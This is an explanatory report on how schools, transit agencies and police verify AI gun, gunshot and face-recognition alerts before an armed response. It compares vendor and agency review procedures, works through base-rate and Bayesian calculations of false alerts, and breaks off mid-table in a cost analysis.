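# Human verification of AI detections before an armed or emergency response

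## How an AI detection becomes a police response

Schools, transit agencies and police forces, especially in the United States, use artificial intelligence to look for guns in camera footage, weapons at entrances and the faces of people on a watchlist, and to listen for gunfire. When the software finds a possible match, it sends an alert that nobody has yet confirmed. Some alerts end with armed officers facing the person the software flagged.

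Suppose a camera outside a high school records a teenager holding something dark, and the software flags a possible gun. Someone has to decide whether to send armed officers immediately, send them after one or several people have checked the image, or not send them. If the gun is real, each check delays the response. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a student fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. If the object is a phone, the main danger is the officers' guns. Having a person check an alert before anyone acts on it is called verification, and schools and police must decide how much to require.

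### Four kinds of detector

Visual gun detection software analyzes footage from a building's existing security cameras. Omnilert, a Virginia company that sells such software, says in *Comparing the Top AI Weapons Detection Providers* that the software searches each frame for the shape, texture and context of a firearm. It can detect only guns that are visible to a camera. In FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*, an executive of ZeroEyes, a competing company, acknowledged that its product detects brandished weapons but would not detect a concealed one. Omnilert's system was running at Antioch, but the gun never came into view of a connected camera. Even a visible gun can be hard to detect. According to *CCTV-Gun* (2023), a handgun in surveillance footage may be a few pixels across, with a hand covering much of it. *Accurate and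 Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) adds changing light and the resemblance of guns to other objects. After an alert, someone usually looks at the image and decides whether to call the police.

*States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) describes walk-through screening, which uses AI software, cameras and electromagnetic sensors to examine students as they enter. Spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles repeatedly set these systems off, and officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, have students hold their laptops above their heads so that staff can see what triggered the sensors. The scanners also miss weapons. Undark reports that in 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack past AI-enhanced scanners. Nor can a scanner detect weapons brought in through another door. After an alert, a guard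 usually does a quick bag search, and the police get involved if the guard finds a weapon.

Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones spread over an area. Software tries to distinguish gunfire from fireworks and other bangs, and estimates the location by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. The system cannot detect a gun until someone fires it. It also provides no images, so a reviewer has little more than a recording to judge. Police usually send a patrol to the estimated location without a description of a suspect.

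Face recognition compares a face in an image with stored faces. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) describe a system they built that does this alongside weapon detection. It turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and looks for the nearest list in its database. If the two are close enough, it reports a match. Otherwise, it labels the person unknown. Such software cannot identify anyone whose picture is missing from the database, and a match does not show whether the person is armed. Police may treat a match as a lead for an investigator. If the cameras run live, nearby officers may stop the person.

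### From sensor to officer

All four detectors feed a similar sequence of steps, and each step can fail in its own way. The first step is the sensor. If the camera points elsewhere or the microphone is out of range, the later steps can't correct the miss, because the people responsible for them never learn there was anything to check.

The software then scores each candidate object by how strongly it resembles a weapon. The score can be high for a harmless object and low for a real gun. Vendors and lawyers sometimes quote it as a probability, which can mislead people. If guns are rare in front of the cameras, far fewer than nine in ten of the objects that score 90% may be guns. A lawsuit over a false alert about a student who had a bag of chips in Baltimore County, Maryland, alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

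The software then issues an alert only if the detection's score is above a confidence threshold. Dumitru and Spînu set the threshold for weapons at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and also require the object to persist over several video frames. A threshold that is too low overwhelms reviewers with false alerts for objects such as notebooks and phones, but raising it too far causes the software to miss real guns.

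The alert goes to phones and screens, often with a still image or a clip. It can reach the wrong people, or so many that nobody is sure who is in charge of it. The Baltimore Banner reported that 15 people received the alert in the Baltimore County case.

Human review may happen at two points: vendor review, by staff of the company that sells the detector, and agency review, by staff of the school district, transit agency or police force that uses it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a system with both, in which Omnilert's monitoring staff review a detection first and school security staff review it next. Either reviewer can mistake a harmless object for a gun or dismiss a real gun. Agency staff may know things a distant reviewer doesn't, such as that the drama club is rehearsing with a prop rifle, but they may also be slow to answer.

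A reviewer who sees no threat can issue a cancellation, a notice to those who received the alert that no response is needed. It works only if everyone who could call the police reads it.

The two reviews can filter out most detections. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, an independent watchdog, found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the district required a call to police, Matthews reports. For every 10,000 flagged objects, then, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to police. These figures don't show whether any of the discarded objects was a gun.

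Dispatch is the order that sends police or other responders to the scene. The typical error at this step is losing information. A software alert may reach the officers as a plain statement that someone has a gun, without the doubts of whoever looked at the picture. In the Maryland case, Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) records that the first officer responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", although safety staff had cancelled the alert about 17 minutes earlier. Part of this step can also be automated. Omnilert advertises automatic responses that include locking doors and notifying police.

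The armed officer on the scene makes the last check, at close range. An officer who expects a gun can mistake an innocent movement for a threat, and an error at this stage can injure or kill someone within seconds.

### Counting the errors

A false alert is an alert with no actual weapon, gunshot or match. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real weapons that the detector flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. The base rate is how often a real weapon occurs among everything the detector examines.

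The counts below are invented. In this example, a detector examines 10,000 objects in people's hands, ten of which are guns, so the base rate is 0.1%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guns flagged | 7 | 9 |
| Guns missed | 3 | 1 |
| False alerts | 63 | 441 |
| All alerts | 70 | 450 |
| Sensitivity | 7 of 10 = 70% | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| Precision | 7 of 70 = 10% | 9 of 450 = 2% |

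Lowering the threshold finds two more guns and adds 378 false alerts, because the scores of guns and harmless objects overlap. A blurred pistol, half hidden by a hand, may score below a phone in good light, so a threshold low enough to catch the pistol also flags the phone. Entrance scanners have the same problem. Kenneth Trump, a consultant on school safety plans, told Blad that schools can lower the scanners' sensitivity to get fewer false alarms, but then risk missing the guns and knives they bought the scanners to find.

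Dumitru and Spînu measured this trade-off in their system's fire and smoke detection. On 4,306 still images, a set of filters that included stricter confidence thresholds cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but also cut the share of real fires and smoke the system caught from 89.7% to 53.6%. On video, checking whether a detection lasted over several frames reduced false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to one, and the system still caught 23 of 24 real events. The clips are few and none of them tests gun detection, but the reason for the difference applies there too. A stricter threshold only applies a tougher test to the same evidence, whereas more frames add new evidence. A human reviewer helps to the extent that they also add something new, such as a longer look at the clip or knowledge of the building.

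The low precision in both columns of the table comes from the base rate. With 9,990 harmless objects to examine, a detector that errs on fewer than one in a hundred of them still produces far more false alerts than there are guns. Published test results can hide this, so a precision figure means little without the share of weapons in the test. Dumitru and Spînu report a precision of 94.3% and a sensitivity of 90.2% for their weapon detector, on 2,191 test images of which only 444 showed no weapon. Judging by the size of their dataset, that is about 100 false detections, or four to five per 100 images. The same detector, run on 10,000 images of which ten show a gun, would find nine guns and make 400 to 500 false detections, for a precision of about 2%. This rough estimate assumes that everyday scenes cause false detections as often as the test images did, and it leaves out the 0.7 threshold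 and the multi-frame rule that a detection must pass to become an alert.

### Checking an alert and testing a product

Verification means that a person checks whether the object in a particular alert is a gun. This differs from testing a product before a school buys it. Testers run the detector on many cases whose answers they know, and measure how often it misses guns and how often it flags something harmless. Even when a product has excellent test results, any given alert could be wrong, so someone has to look at it.

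Human verification also cannot replace testing the detector, because reviewers see only what the software flags. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the screens in the company's operations centre stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. Careful reviewers can therefore filter out false alerts, but they cannot catch guns the software misses.

Most existing test results come from research datasets. *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance* (2025), a review of 101 studies, reports precision of 78% to 99.5% and sensitivity of 83% to 97%, and lists inconsistent evaluation criteria and limited real-world validation among the field's problems. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

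### How widely schools use these systems

The best recent figures come from an EdWeek Research Center survey conducted between March and May 2026. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 25% of respondents had AI that monitors security cameras for threats or fights, and 21% had passive screening that identifies weapons without metal detectors. Only 116 district leaders and 41 principals answered the question, so the 25% has a margin of error of about seven points. The camera-monitoring category also includes software that looks for fights but not guns. *School security industry may be booming* cites a Campus Safety Magazine survey in which about 24% of schools had video weapons detection and 14% had gunshot detection.

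Undark, relying on what it calls limited data, gives a much lower estimate of hundreds of school buildings. Omnilert alone claims more than 600 schools in 50 districts, and FOX 2 Detroit reports that school districts in 46 states use ZeroEyes. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the surveys, since a quarter of the nearly 100,000 public schools in the United States would be nearly 25,000. Part of the gap may exist because a district leader can truthfully answer yes when only one building has the software.

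New laws may soon expand the use of weapons detection. Blad reports that in March 2026 legislators in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island were considering bills to require it at the entrances of all public schools, and that the Georgia bill had passed the state's House. Transit agencies are also buying these systems. The Las Vegas area's agency has installed ZeroEyes in all its transit centres.

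No federal agency tracks the use of AI detection systems, Blad notes. The federal government does survey principals about school security, and *School safety and security measures*, from the National Center for Education Statistics, covers 20 measures in the 2021–22 round. Federal data show that 6.2% of high schools checked students with metal detectors every day that year. There is no such official figure for AI detectors, nor an official count of their true or false alerts, only what individual districts, vendors and investigators have published.

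## The checks that vendors and agencies use

Buyers of a detector must decide who will check its alerts. Some vendors check alerts themselves, and others leave it to the customer. Most public descriptions of these checks come from vendors, who explain how a check should run but often omit basic facts such as how long reviewers train.

### Gun detection with the vendor's own reviewers

ZeroEyes promises on its website that its own staff review every alert "before any notification is sent". An earlier version of the page gives the steps. An image appears on an analyst's screen with a green box around the suspected gun. The analyst enlarges the image and decides whether the gun is real, which ZeroEyes says can take under a second. The analyst then presses a "dispatch" button or marks the detection as a false positive.

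Pressing the button sends the alert to the phones and computers of school staff, local police and the school resource officer (a police officer posted to the school). One ZeroEyes employee calls contacts at the school to confirm that they received it, while another calls 911. Some 911 centres also get the alert on screen through RapidSOS, a service that passes data to emergency call centres.

In a leaflet about the operations centre, ZeroEyes (2026) lists more tasks for the analyst, who judges whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who nearby is at risk, and looks at other camera angles if there are any. According to the leaflet, verification can be "as fast as 3-5 seconds", but this is a best case, and ZeroEyes gives no typical or longest time alongside it. An analyst may well recognize a rifle in a clear picture that quickly, but would hardly have time to check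 a second camera. The leaflet's figure covers verification itself, while the figure on the earlier web page covers the time from verification to notification.

ZeroEyes tunes its software to prioritize finding guns over avoiding false alerts, which makes its analysts even more important. The company explains in its FAQ that it does this because analysts filter out the mistakes. The images they review can be poor. The software can detect a gun that fills only about 0.1% of the frame. In a full high-definition frame, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a patch roughly 45 pixels square, and enlarging it adds no detail.

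ZeroEyes has described its reviewers as military veterans and former police officers, though in another version of the text it says only that "many of them" are. In a job advertisement, the company lists military, police and public safety experience as preferred rather than required, and asks for people who can monitor alerts "for hours at a time with unwavering focus". Someone who has carried a rifle may recognize one quickly, but that experience may not help much in identifying a blurred phone. ZeroEyes does not state in any of these documents how long it trains analysts on images or what score they must reach.

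An analyst who sees a harmless object can dismiss the alert before anyone outside the company hears of it. ZeroEyes says its staff relay updates until the authorities confirm that the scene is secure, but it doesn't say whether an analyst or a principal can cancel an alert after the analyst has pressed "dispatch". The school and 911 are notified at the same time, so the school cannot correct the analyst before 911 hears of the alert. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes one alert that passed this check.

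IntelliSee's software looks for guns as well as wet floors and loitering. According to CBS Colorado's *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns*, the 27J district in Colorado uses it on outdoor cameras at its high schools. The company's chief executive, Scott Keplinger, told the station that the alert goes out "once it's been validated and verified", after which his team alerts the police and the school. His quoted remarks don't make clear whether a person or a program does the validating. The district's safety director said that people still make the decisions, but the people he named, the district's own teams and local police, get involved after the alert.

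IntelliSee's brochure for schools, *AI-Powered Risk Detection for Education* (2026), advertises software that will "automatically notify your team" and can start a lockdown within seconds of detecting a drawn weapon. It doesn't mention a human check, so it's unclear whether employees or software validate the alerts. The procedure resembles that of ZeroEyes if employees do, but if software does, police could be told about a gun in a picture that nobody has looked at.

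### Omnilert and Baltimore County's route

Omnilert lets the customer choose who reviews detections. "We don't dictate your security procedures," the company writes in *Professional Monitoring*. Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification for Emerging Security Threats* lists the company's own monitoring staff, the customer's security operations centre, other staff the customer designates, and outside monitoring companies. Customers can combine these.

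Reviewers get a still of the whole scene, a close-up of the suspected gun, a short clip and a map. The clip is more useful than a single image because it can show the object from different angles or show the person eating it. From the same screen, the reviewer can tap or click to start Omnilert's automatic responses, including the call to police, without anyone else's approval.

Omnilert cites certifications for its own monitoring service from UL, a product-safety company, and from the Five Diamond programme of The Monitoring Association, a trade body. It says its agents have worked in law enforcement, healthcare or the military. It does not state how much time they have to review an alert, or how accurately they must tell guns from other objects.

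Customers who don't use the monitoring service can have alerts sent straight to their own staff. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* says that operations centres can receive "verified or unverified" alerts and that the product always keeps a "human in the loop". Both statements can be true, but the human may be a professional in a monitoring centre or a school administrator with a phone.

Baltimore County pays for the monitoring service, at $560,000 a year according to the state inspector general's findings as Matthews reports them, and adds its own reviewers. As designed, an alert takes this route:

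1. Omnilert's software flags an object, and the company's monitoring staff either discard the detection or forward it to the district.
2. Safety staff in the district's central Department of School Safety review the alert immediately and either validate or cancel it.
3. If they validate it, the department notifies the county police, who start a response. If they cancel it, nobody takes further action.
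4. Other administrators and staff receive the alerts and the cancellations "for awareness purposes".

Baltimore County Public Schools did not mention the first step in the public account it gave in October 2025. A parent reading that account would conclude that district staff are the first people to see a detection.

The same account gives one of the few published figures for how long an agency review takes. At Kenwood High School that month, Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, three people had reviewed it, decided that no police response was needed, and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police.

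Other police officers had also received the alert. Of its 15 recipients, ten worked for the county police department and five for the school system, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on the inspector general's findings. They received it before the district had reviewed it, although the district says police should hear only about validated alerts. The district's statement mentions only school administrators and staff as people who receive alerts for awareness, and gives no instructions for a police officer who receives an unvalidated alert.

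Principals were told to work with the central security staff, but this depended on each recipient's restraint, because anyone with the picture on their phone could call an officer. Kenwood's principal did so without noticing the cancellation. The district has since told administrators to take any concern directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The inspector general also advised the district to review how many people receive alerts, and warned that the schools lose control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

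This makes training the awareness recipients nearly as important as training the reviewers. School officials told the inspector general's investigators that administrators and principals had in-person training before the system went live. The investigators could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance logs. According to the Banner, they found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. After the incident, the district retrained all administrators and its police partners.

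### Listening for gunfire

ShotSpotter is an acoustic gunshot detection system. When its sensors pick up a bang, software classifies the sound, and the recording goes to a review centre run by SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter. An employee there confirms or changes the classification, with a target of under 60 seconds, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024). The reviewer listens to the audio and looks at the waveform, the number of sensors that registered the sound and the direction it came from. If the reviewer decides it was gunfire, the company sends the police an alert that includes the number of shots and any sign of several shooters or automatic weapons.

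Much of what outsiders know about the instructions for ShotSpotter's reviewers comes from a confidential 19-page manual described in the Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* (2023). Reviewers consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether the audio pattern resembles "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they feel 100% certain. Sufficiently compelling audio can outweigh everything else. The company has other training and operating manuals but treats them as trade secrets.

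ShotSpotter reviewers can overrule the software in either direction, whereas ZeroEyes analysts can only accept or reject what their software has flagged as a gun. In a Chicago case, ShotSpotter's software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot. Such a change can start a police response to a sound the software judged harmless, which may catch a real shooting that the software missed or create a false alert. The company said in 2021 that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. Reviewers don't hear every sound, because the software first filters out noises likely to be fireworks or helicopters, according to a court filing that describes ShotSpotter. The Chicago case suggests that some apparent firecrackers still reach a reviewer.

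New York's police asked the company to send alerts only for firm classifications, not for "probable gunfire". The manual presents this as a way to make reviewers decisive and keep doubtful alerts from going out. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press feared that reviewers short of time would instead call a doubtful sound a gunshot. Either effect is possible, and in both cases officers can't tell from an alert whether the reviewer was certain or barely persuaded.

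Until June 2022, reviewers could also consider whether the software had high confidence that a sound was gunfire. The company then stopped showing them the confidence rating, saying it wanted them to prioritize elements more closely linked to accurate human assessment. This should make reviewers' judgments more independent, but not fully, because reviewers who must confirm or change the software's classification still know what it was.

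SoundThinking describes its training more specifically than the camera companies do. It says reviewers complete a two-month certification course that requires them to detect gunfire with 99% accuracy. An employee testified in 2013 that training included hundreds of audio samples and visits to rifle ranges, and that the company liked to hire musicians as well as former soldiers and police officers. The 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test recordings are. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University who read the manual, told the Associated Press that some recordings are obviously gunfire, while others are a series of pings that you "can convince yourself" are shots.

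In New York the alert goes to the police department's Operations Division, then to the precinct, and officers receive it on their phones. Police can look at nearby security cameras, but the Comptroller's auditors describe no second review at which someone could cancel the alert. Officers went out on all 940 alerts in June 2023. Before 2011 the company had no reviewers of its own, and local police and 911 dispatchers judged each sound.

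### A search at the entrance

Walk-through screening allows the most direct check, because someone can open the person's bag. According to Evolv (2026), when a person sets off its Express scanner, a light turns red and a tablet shows the operator a picture of the person with a red box around the place to search. The operator searches there, finds the object and tags it on the tablet. An operator who needs support can press a "Request Assistance" button, which sends an email or text to people the venue has chosen in advance.

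Evolv's brief does not specify how long a search should take, how operators train or who calls the police. A guard who finds a gun may need help sooner than someone could respond to an email, so the school has to arrange that help itself. The guard is also within reach of someone who may be armed, unlike a remote reviewer. If the object is a water bottle, however, the student loses some time and privacy, but no police officer has arrived expecting a gunman.

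The red box saves time by replacing a full search, but it also makes the human check depend more on the software, because a guard who looks only inside the box may miss a second weapon elsewhere. Staff rely on the software even more with eXpedite, Evolv's X-ray scanner for bags, which shows a red or green light so that nobody has to interpret an X-ray image. Evolv says this suits schools, where teachers and office staff often help with security. Staff can see the X-ray on a tablet when a bag needs attention, but they have no reason to look after a green light.

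Supervisors can watch Express alerts live through an online portal, and customers can connect the scanner to mass notification systems. A school could therefore choose to notify people of an alert before the guard has opened the bag.

### Speed and protection

These procedures form four types: vendor review only, agency review only, both in sequence, and notification in parallel with review.

When only the vendor reviews detections, as at ZeroEyes and ShotSpotter, a single company employee checks each one before it goes to the police. This is fast because the reviewer is already on duty at a screen. Dismissed detections also don't disturb anyone at the school. But nobody who knows the building sees the image before police do, and if the reviewer wrongly dismisses a gun, nobody at the school sees the image.

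An Omnilert customer that relies on its own staff has agency review only, and a guard's bag search also falls into this category. The people making the decision know the building and can send someone to look. How quickly they respond depends on whether anyone is free, which is harder to guarantee at night than during lessons. They also have to deal with every false alert the software produces. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of flagged objects, so without it the district's reviewers would have 25 times as many to examine.

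When the two reviews happen in sequence, a false alert has to get past two people, and the second has local knowledge. At Kenwood this worked as intended up to the cancellation. Omnilert's staff had forwarded the alert, and the district's reviewers rejected it within about two minutes. However, the two delays add up, and the second reviewer could also dismiss a real gun. Two minutes is a long time if someone is already shooting, but it matters less if the police are far away. The first officer reached Kenwood six minutes after the principal's call.

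When notification runs in parallel with review, other people receive the alert while a reviewer is still deciding. If the gun is real, this saves the entire review time, so staff can lock doors or officers can start driving sooner. If the reviewer dismisses the alert, everyone who received it has to be told. This isn't necessary when a ZeroEyes analyst rejects a detection, because nobody else has heard of it. Baltimore County combined two reviews in sequence with parallel notification, so a single principal who missed a text message could undo the work of both sets of reviewers. Sending early notice only to people who can lock a door would carry less risk than sending it to people who can bring armed officers.

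In the table, "not stated" means that neither the vendor's descriptions nor the press and audit accounts give an answer.

| System and type | Who looks | At what | For how long | Training | Who can stop an alert | Who calls the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes: vendor review only | Company analyst | Enlarged still; other cameras if available | 3–5 seconds at best; typical time not stated | Military or police experience preferred; length of training not stated | Analyst, before dispatch; afterwards not stated | ZeroEyes |
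| Omnilert: customer chooses the type | Company, customer or outside monitoring staff | Still, close-up, clip and map | Not stated | Company staff: professional backgrounds and industry certifications; length not stated | Whoever the customer has chosen as reviewer | Reviewer, with a tap, if the customer's plan includes it |
| Baltimore County: both in sequence, plus parallel notification | Omnilert staff, then district safety staff | Omnilert's images and clip | District: about 2 minutes at Kenwood; Omnilert: not stated | District calls its reviewers trained; content not stated | District safety staff | District safety staff, after validation |
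| IntelliSee: type unclear | Not stated | Still image | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | IntelliSee |
| ShotSpotter: vendor review only | Company reviewer | Audio, waveform and sensor data | Under 60 seconds | Two-month course, by the company's account | Reviewer, before the alert; afterwards not stated | No call needed; the alert goes straight to police |
| Evolv Express: agency review only | Operator at the entrance | Marked picture, then the bag or person | Not stated | Not stated | Operator, by searching; formal procedure not stated | Not stated |

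## What probability and costs imply about how much checking is enough

Each reviewer between an alert and the police stops some false alerts but adds some delay. Whether adding a reviewer is worthwhile depends on how likely the alert is to be real before anyone looks at it, how often reviewers err, and how bad a needless or late response would be. Probability theory shows how to combine the first two. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the third, so any calculation has to use assumed values for it.

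### Why most alerts are false

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, follows from the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-alert rate, which is the share of harmless objects that the detector flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-alert rate]

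Suppose the detectors in a large group of school districts scan 125 guns and 9.9 million harmless objects. They flag 80% of the guns, which makes 100 real alerts, and one in a thousand of the harmless objects, which makes 9,900 false alerts. Of the 10,000 alerts, 100 are real, so the precision is 1%. These inputs and the reviewers' error rates used below are illustrative.

A vendor's accuracy figure is of very little use in estimating how many alerts will be real. The detector in this example correctly classifies 99.9% of the objects it examines, but software that never issued an alert would correctly classify 99.999% of them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point with a model that reaches 99% accuracy without finding any rare events.

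Video makes the problem worse because the software analyzes so many frames, and each one can produce a false detection. Sentinel Security's *The School Security Challenge*, a reseller's sales page, advertises software that analyzes over 36,000 frames a second. AmmoLand's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Bag of Doritos for a Pistol* says Baltimore County's schools have 7,000 cameras, which would produce roughly that many frames if each recorded five a second. At 36,000 frames a second, the software would analyze about a billion frames in an eight-hour school day. If it wrongly detected a gun in one frame per million, it would do so about 1,000 times a day.

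Those would not be 1,000 separate alerts, because if the software mistakes a phone for a gun in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Dumitru and Spînu's system therefore holds back repeat alarms about the same subject on the same camera, and it also requires a detection to last over several frames. An older system, described in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017), waited for five successive frames before raising an alarm. It missed clearly visible pistols in three of 30 scenes. Such rules can remove a large share of the false alerts, but because guns are rare, the software must be extremely selective for most of its alerts to be real.

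Face recognition has the same difficulty. The German Federal Police tested it on passers-by at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Friedrich, Antes and colleagues (2020), in *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?*, report that it wrongly flagged about one person in 150 in the first phase and one in 294 in the second. If 100,000 people walk past such a camera and one of them is wanted, even the lower error rate gives about 340 false matches and at most one true match.

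### False alerts in mass surveillance

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, examines whether requiring several suspicious signs at once avoids this problem in systems that pool many records about each person, such as places visited and payments made. In his main example, a system compares each resident of a city with 1,000 suspicious attributes. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

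The system raises an alert when a person matches at least 15 of 1,000 attributes. An innocent person matches five on average, and about one in 4,400 matches 15 or more. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is much smaller, about 3 in 10^35, but the system accepts any 15, and there are an enormous number of ways to pick them. In a city of a million innocent people, it would raise about 226 false alerts. If the city also had ten real targets and the system caught them all, only about 4% of its alerts would be real.

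More data can make this much worse. If the system doubled the attributes to 2,000 and kept the threshold at 15, the same calculation would give about 83,000 false alerts. A higher threshold would reduce them but would also miss more real targets. Pollanen contrasts this with DNA profiles, where the chance of a coincidental match is around one in a trillion. Police can search a million profiles and treat a match as strong evidence because they expect almost no coincidental matches.

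Pollanen's figures come from a model that he had no operational surveillance data to test, and his main example assumes that one match doesn't make another more likely. Gun detection is also a simpler case, since doubling the cameras should roughly double the false alerts instead of multiplying them several hundredfold. But his treatment of related evidence still applies. If a person's movements stay similar for about a month at a time, a year of daily location records provides only about as much evidence as six independent ones. Several opinions about one photograph can likewise provide little more evidence than one.

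### The value of a second reviewer

Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of real guns and 5% of false alerts. The table follows the 10,000 alerts from the example.

| Stage | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One reviewer confirms | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| A second, fully independent reviewer also confirms | about 90 | about 25 | 78% |
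| The second reviewer repeats the first one's errors | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The second reviewer simply agrees half the time and judges independently otherwise | about 93 | about 260 | 26% |

One reviewer stops 95% of the false alerts, but five out of six confirmed alerts are still false. An officer told that a trained person has verified a gun would probably assume the alert is far more likely to be true.

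*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a shortcut for such calculations. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone is to flag a real case than a false one, which for this reviewer is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. If only 1% of cases are real, the ratio must reach 99 before a flag is right half the time, and 891 before it is right nine times in ten. If two such reviewers independently flag the same case, their combined ratio is 19 × 19 = 361, so they are right more than half the time but less than nine times in ten. Pollanen wrote about tools that predict which defendants will commit violence before trial, but the formula also applies to human judgment.

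He also proves that rescaling a score cannot improve this ratio. A vendor could adjust its software so that objects scoring 90% were guns nine times in ten, but the software would still rank the same phones above the same half-hidden pistols.

A third independent reviewer would raise the chance to nearly 99%. But each reviewer also dismisses some real guns. Of the 100 real guns the software flagged, one reviewer would dismiss five, two would dismiss about ten between them, and three would dismiss 14. The software failed to flag another 25.

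The rise to 78% requires the reviewers to judge independently, so that the second still has only a 5% chance of confirming a false alert that the first has confirmed. If the second simply accepts the first reviewer's decision one time in ten, the chance that a gun confirmed by both is real falls from 78% to 56%.

A reviewer who knows what someone else decided may not judge independently. In *Why AI fails with image classification and computer vision*, David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, describes an alert at Brazoswood High School in Texas. The software mistook a shadow on a drainage ditch, lined up with a person walking past, for a gun. Riedman argues that someone who regularly watched that camera would have known about the ditch, but a reviewer who receives a flagged image is "psychologically primed to see a gun too". According to MomLeft's *Can AI Stop School Shootings?*,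 a human reviewer agreed with the software. One case can't show that priming caused the error, since the shadow may simply have looked like a gun.

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still both be wrong about the same picture. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports a similar problem in machines. Two different detectors raised false alarms on similar images, mostly of things that look like smoke or fire, such as fog and clouds. Some real fires were also so hard to see that the detectors missed them at every usable threshold. An average error rate hides such cases. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false alerts overall but half of those in which a phone is held like a pistol, a second reviewer with the same picture will often make the same mistake.

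A second check is therefore worth most when it brings new evidence. Education Week (2025) reports that VOLT, a company whose software flags potential risks on school cameras, has its reviewers watch a few seconds before and after the flagged moment. Agency staff can look at a live camera or draw on their local knowledge. It should also help if the second reviewer decides before learning the first one's verdict. That is hard to arrange when a vendor forwards only the alerts it has confirmed, because receiving an alert reveals the verdict.

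A rejection is informative too. In the example, one reviewer dismisses 9,405 false alerts and five real ones, so about one in 1,900 rejected alerts involves a real gun. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) calculates the probabilities after positive and negative findings, and when each finding would lead someone to act. If an agency sends officers either way, the check takes time and protects nobody. This happened at Kenwood High School, where reviewers rejected the alert and police came anyway.

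### When to check before sending armed officers

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient at once, test first or do nothing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes Pauker and Kassirer's method, which uses two probability thresholds to make this choice. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to be worth a test. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test first. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains the upper threshold with a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that testing is pointless, because the doctor would treat even after a negative result.

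The same reasoning gives a rule for alerts. It uses these symbols, with all benefits, harms and costs in the same unit:

- p is the chance that the alert is real before the check.
- r is the share of real alerts that the reviewer confirms, and f is the share of false alerts that they confirm.
- H is the harm of an armed response to a false alert.
- B is the benefit of responding at once to a real gun.
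- c is the cost of each second's delay when the gun is real, and t is the length of the check in seconds.
- k is the cost of the check itself, such as the reviewer's pay.

Sending officers at once brings the benefit B when the alert is real and the harm H when it is false. Its average value is pB − (1−p)H. If someone checks first, officers go only when the reviewer confirms, and they go t seconds later. The average value is then p·r·(B − c·t) − (1−p)·f·H − k. Comparing the two shows that checking first is better when

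(1−p)(1−f)H > p[(1−r)B + r·c·t] + k

The left side is the harm avoided when the reviewer stops false alerts. The right side contains the benefit lost when the reviewer dismisses real guns, the benefit lost by delaying the response to the real guns the reviewer confirms, and the cost of the check. Delay cannot remove more than the whole benefit of a response, so c·t cannot exceed B.

To test the rule, we keep the example's values for p, r and f, and set B to 1,000 points, k to 0.01 and t to ten seconds per check. With H = 1 and c = 1, the left side is 0.94 and the right side is about 0.61, so checking first is narrowly better. The next table extends the calculation to higher values and to a second, independent check. It shows each policy's average value in points, where ignoring every alert scores zero.

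| Harm of a false armed response (H) | Cost of each second (c) | No check | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1 | Low: 1 | 9.0 | **9.3** | 8.8 |
| Low: 1 | High: 50 | **9.0** | 4.7 | 0.0 |
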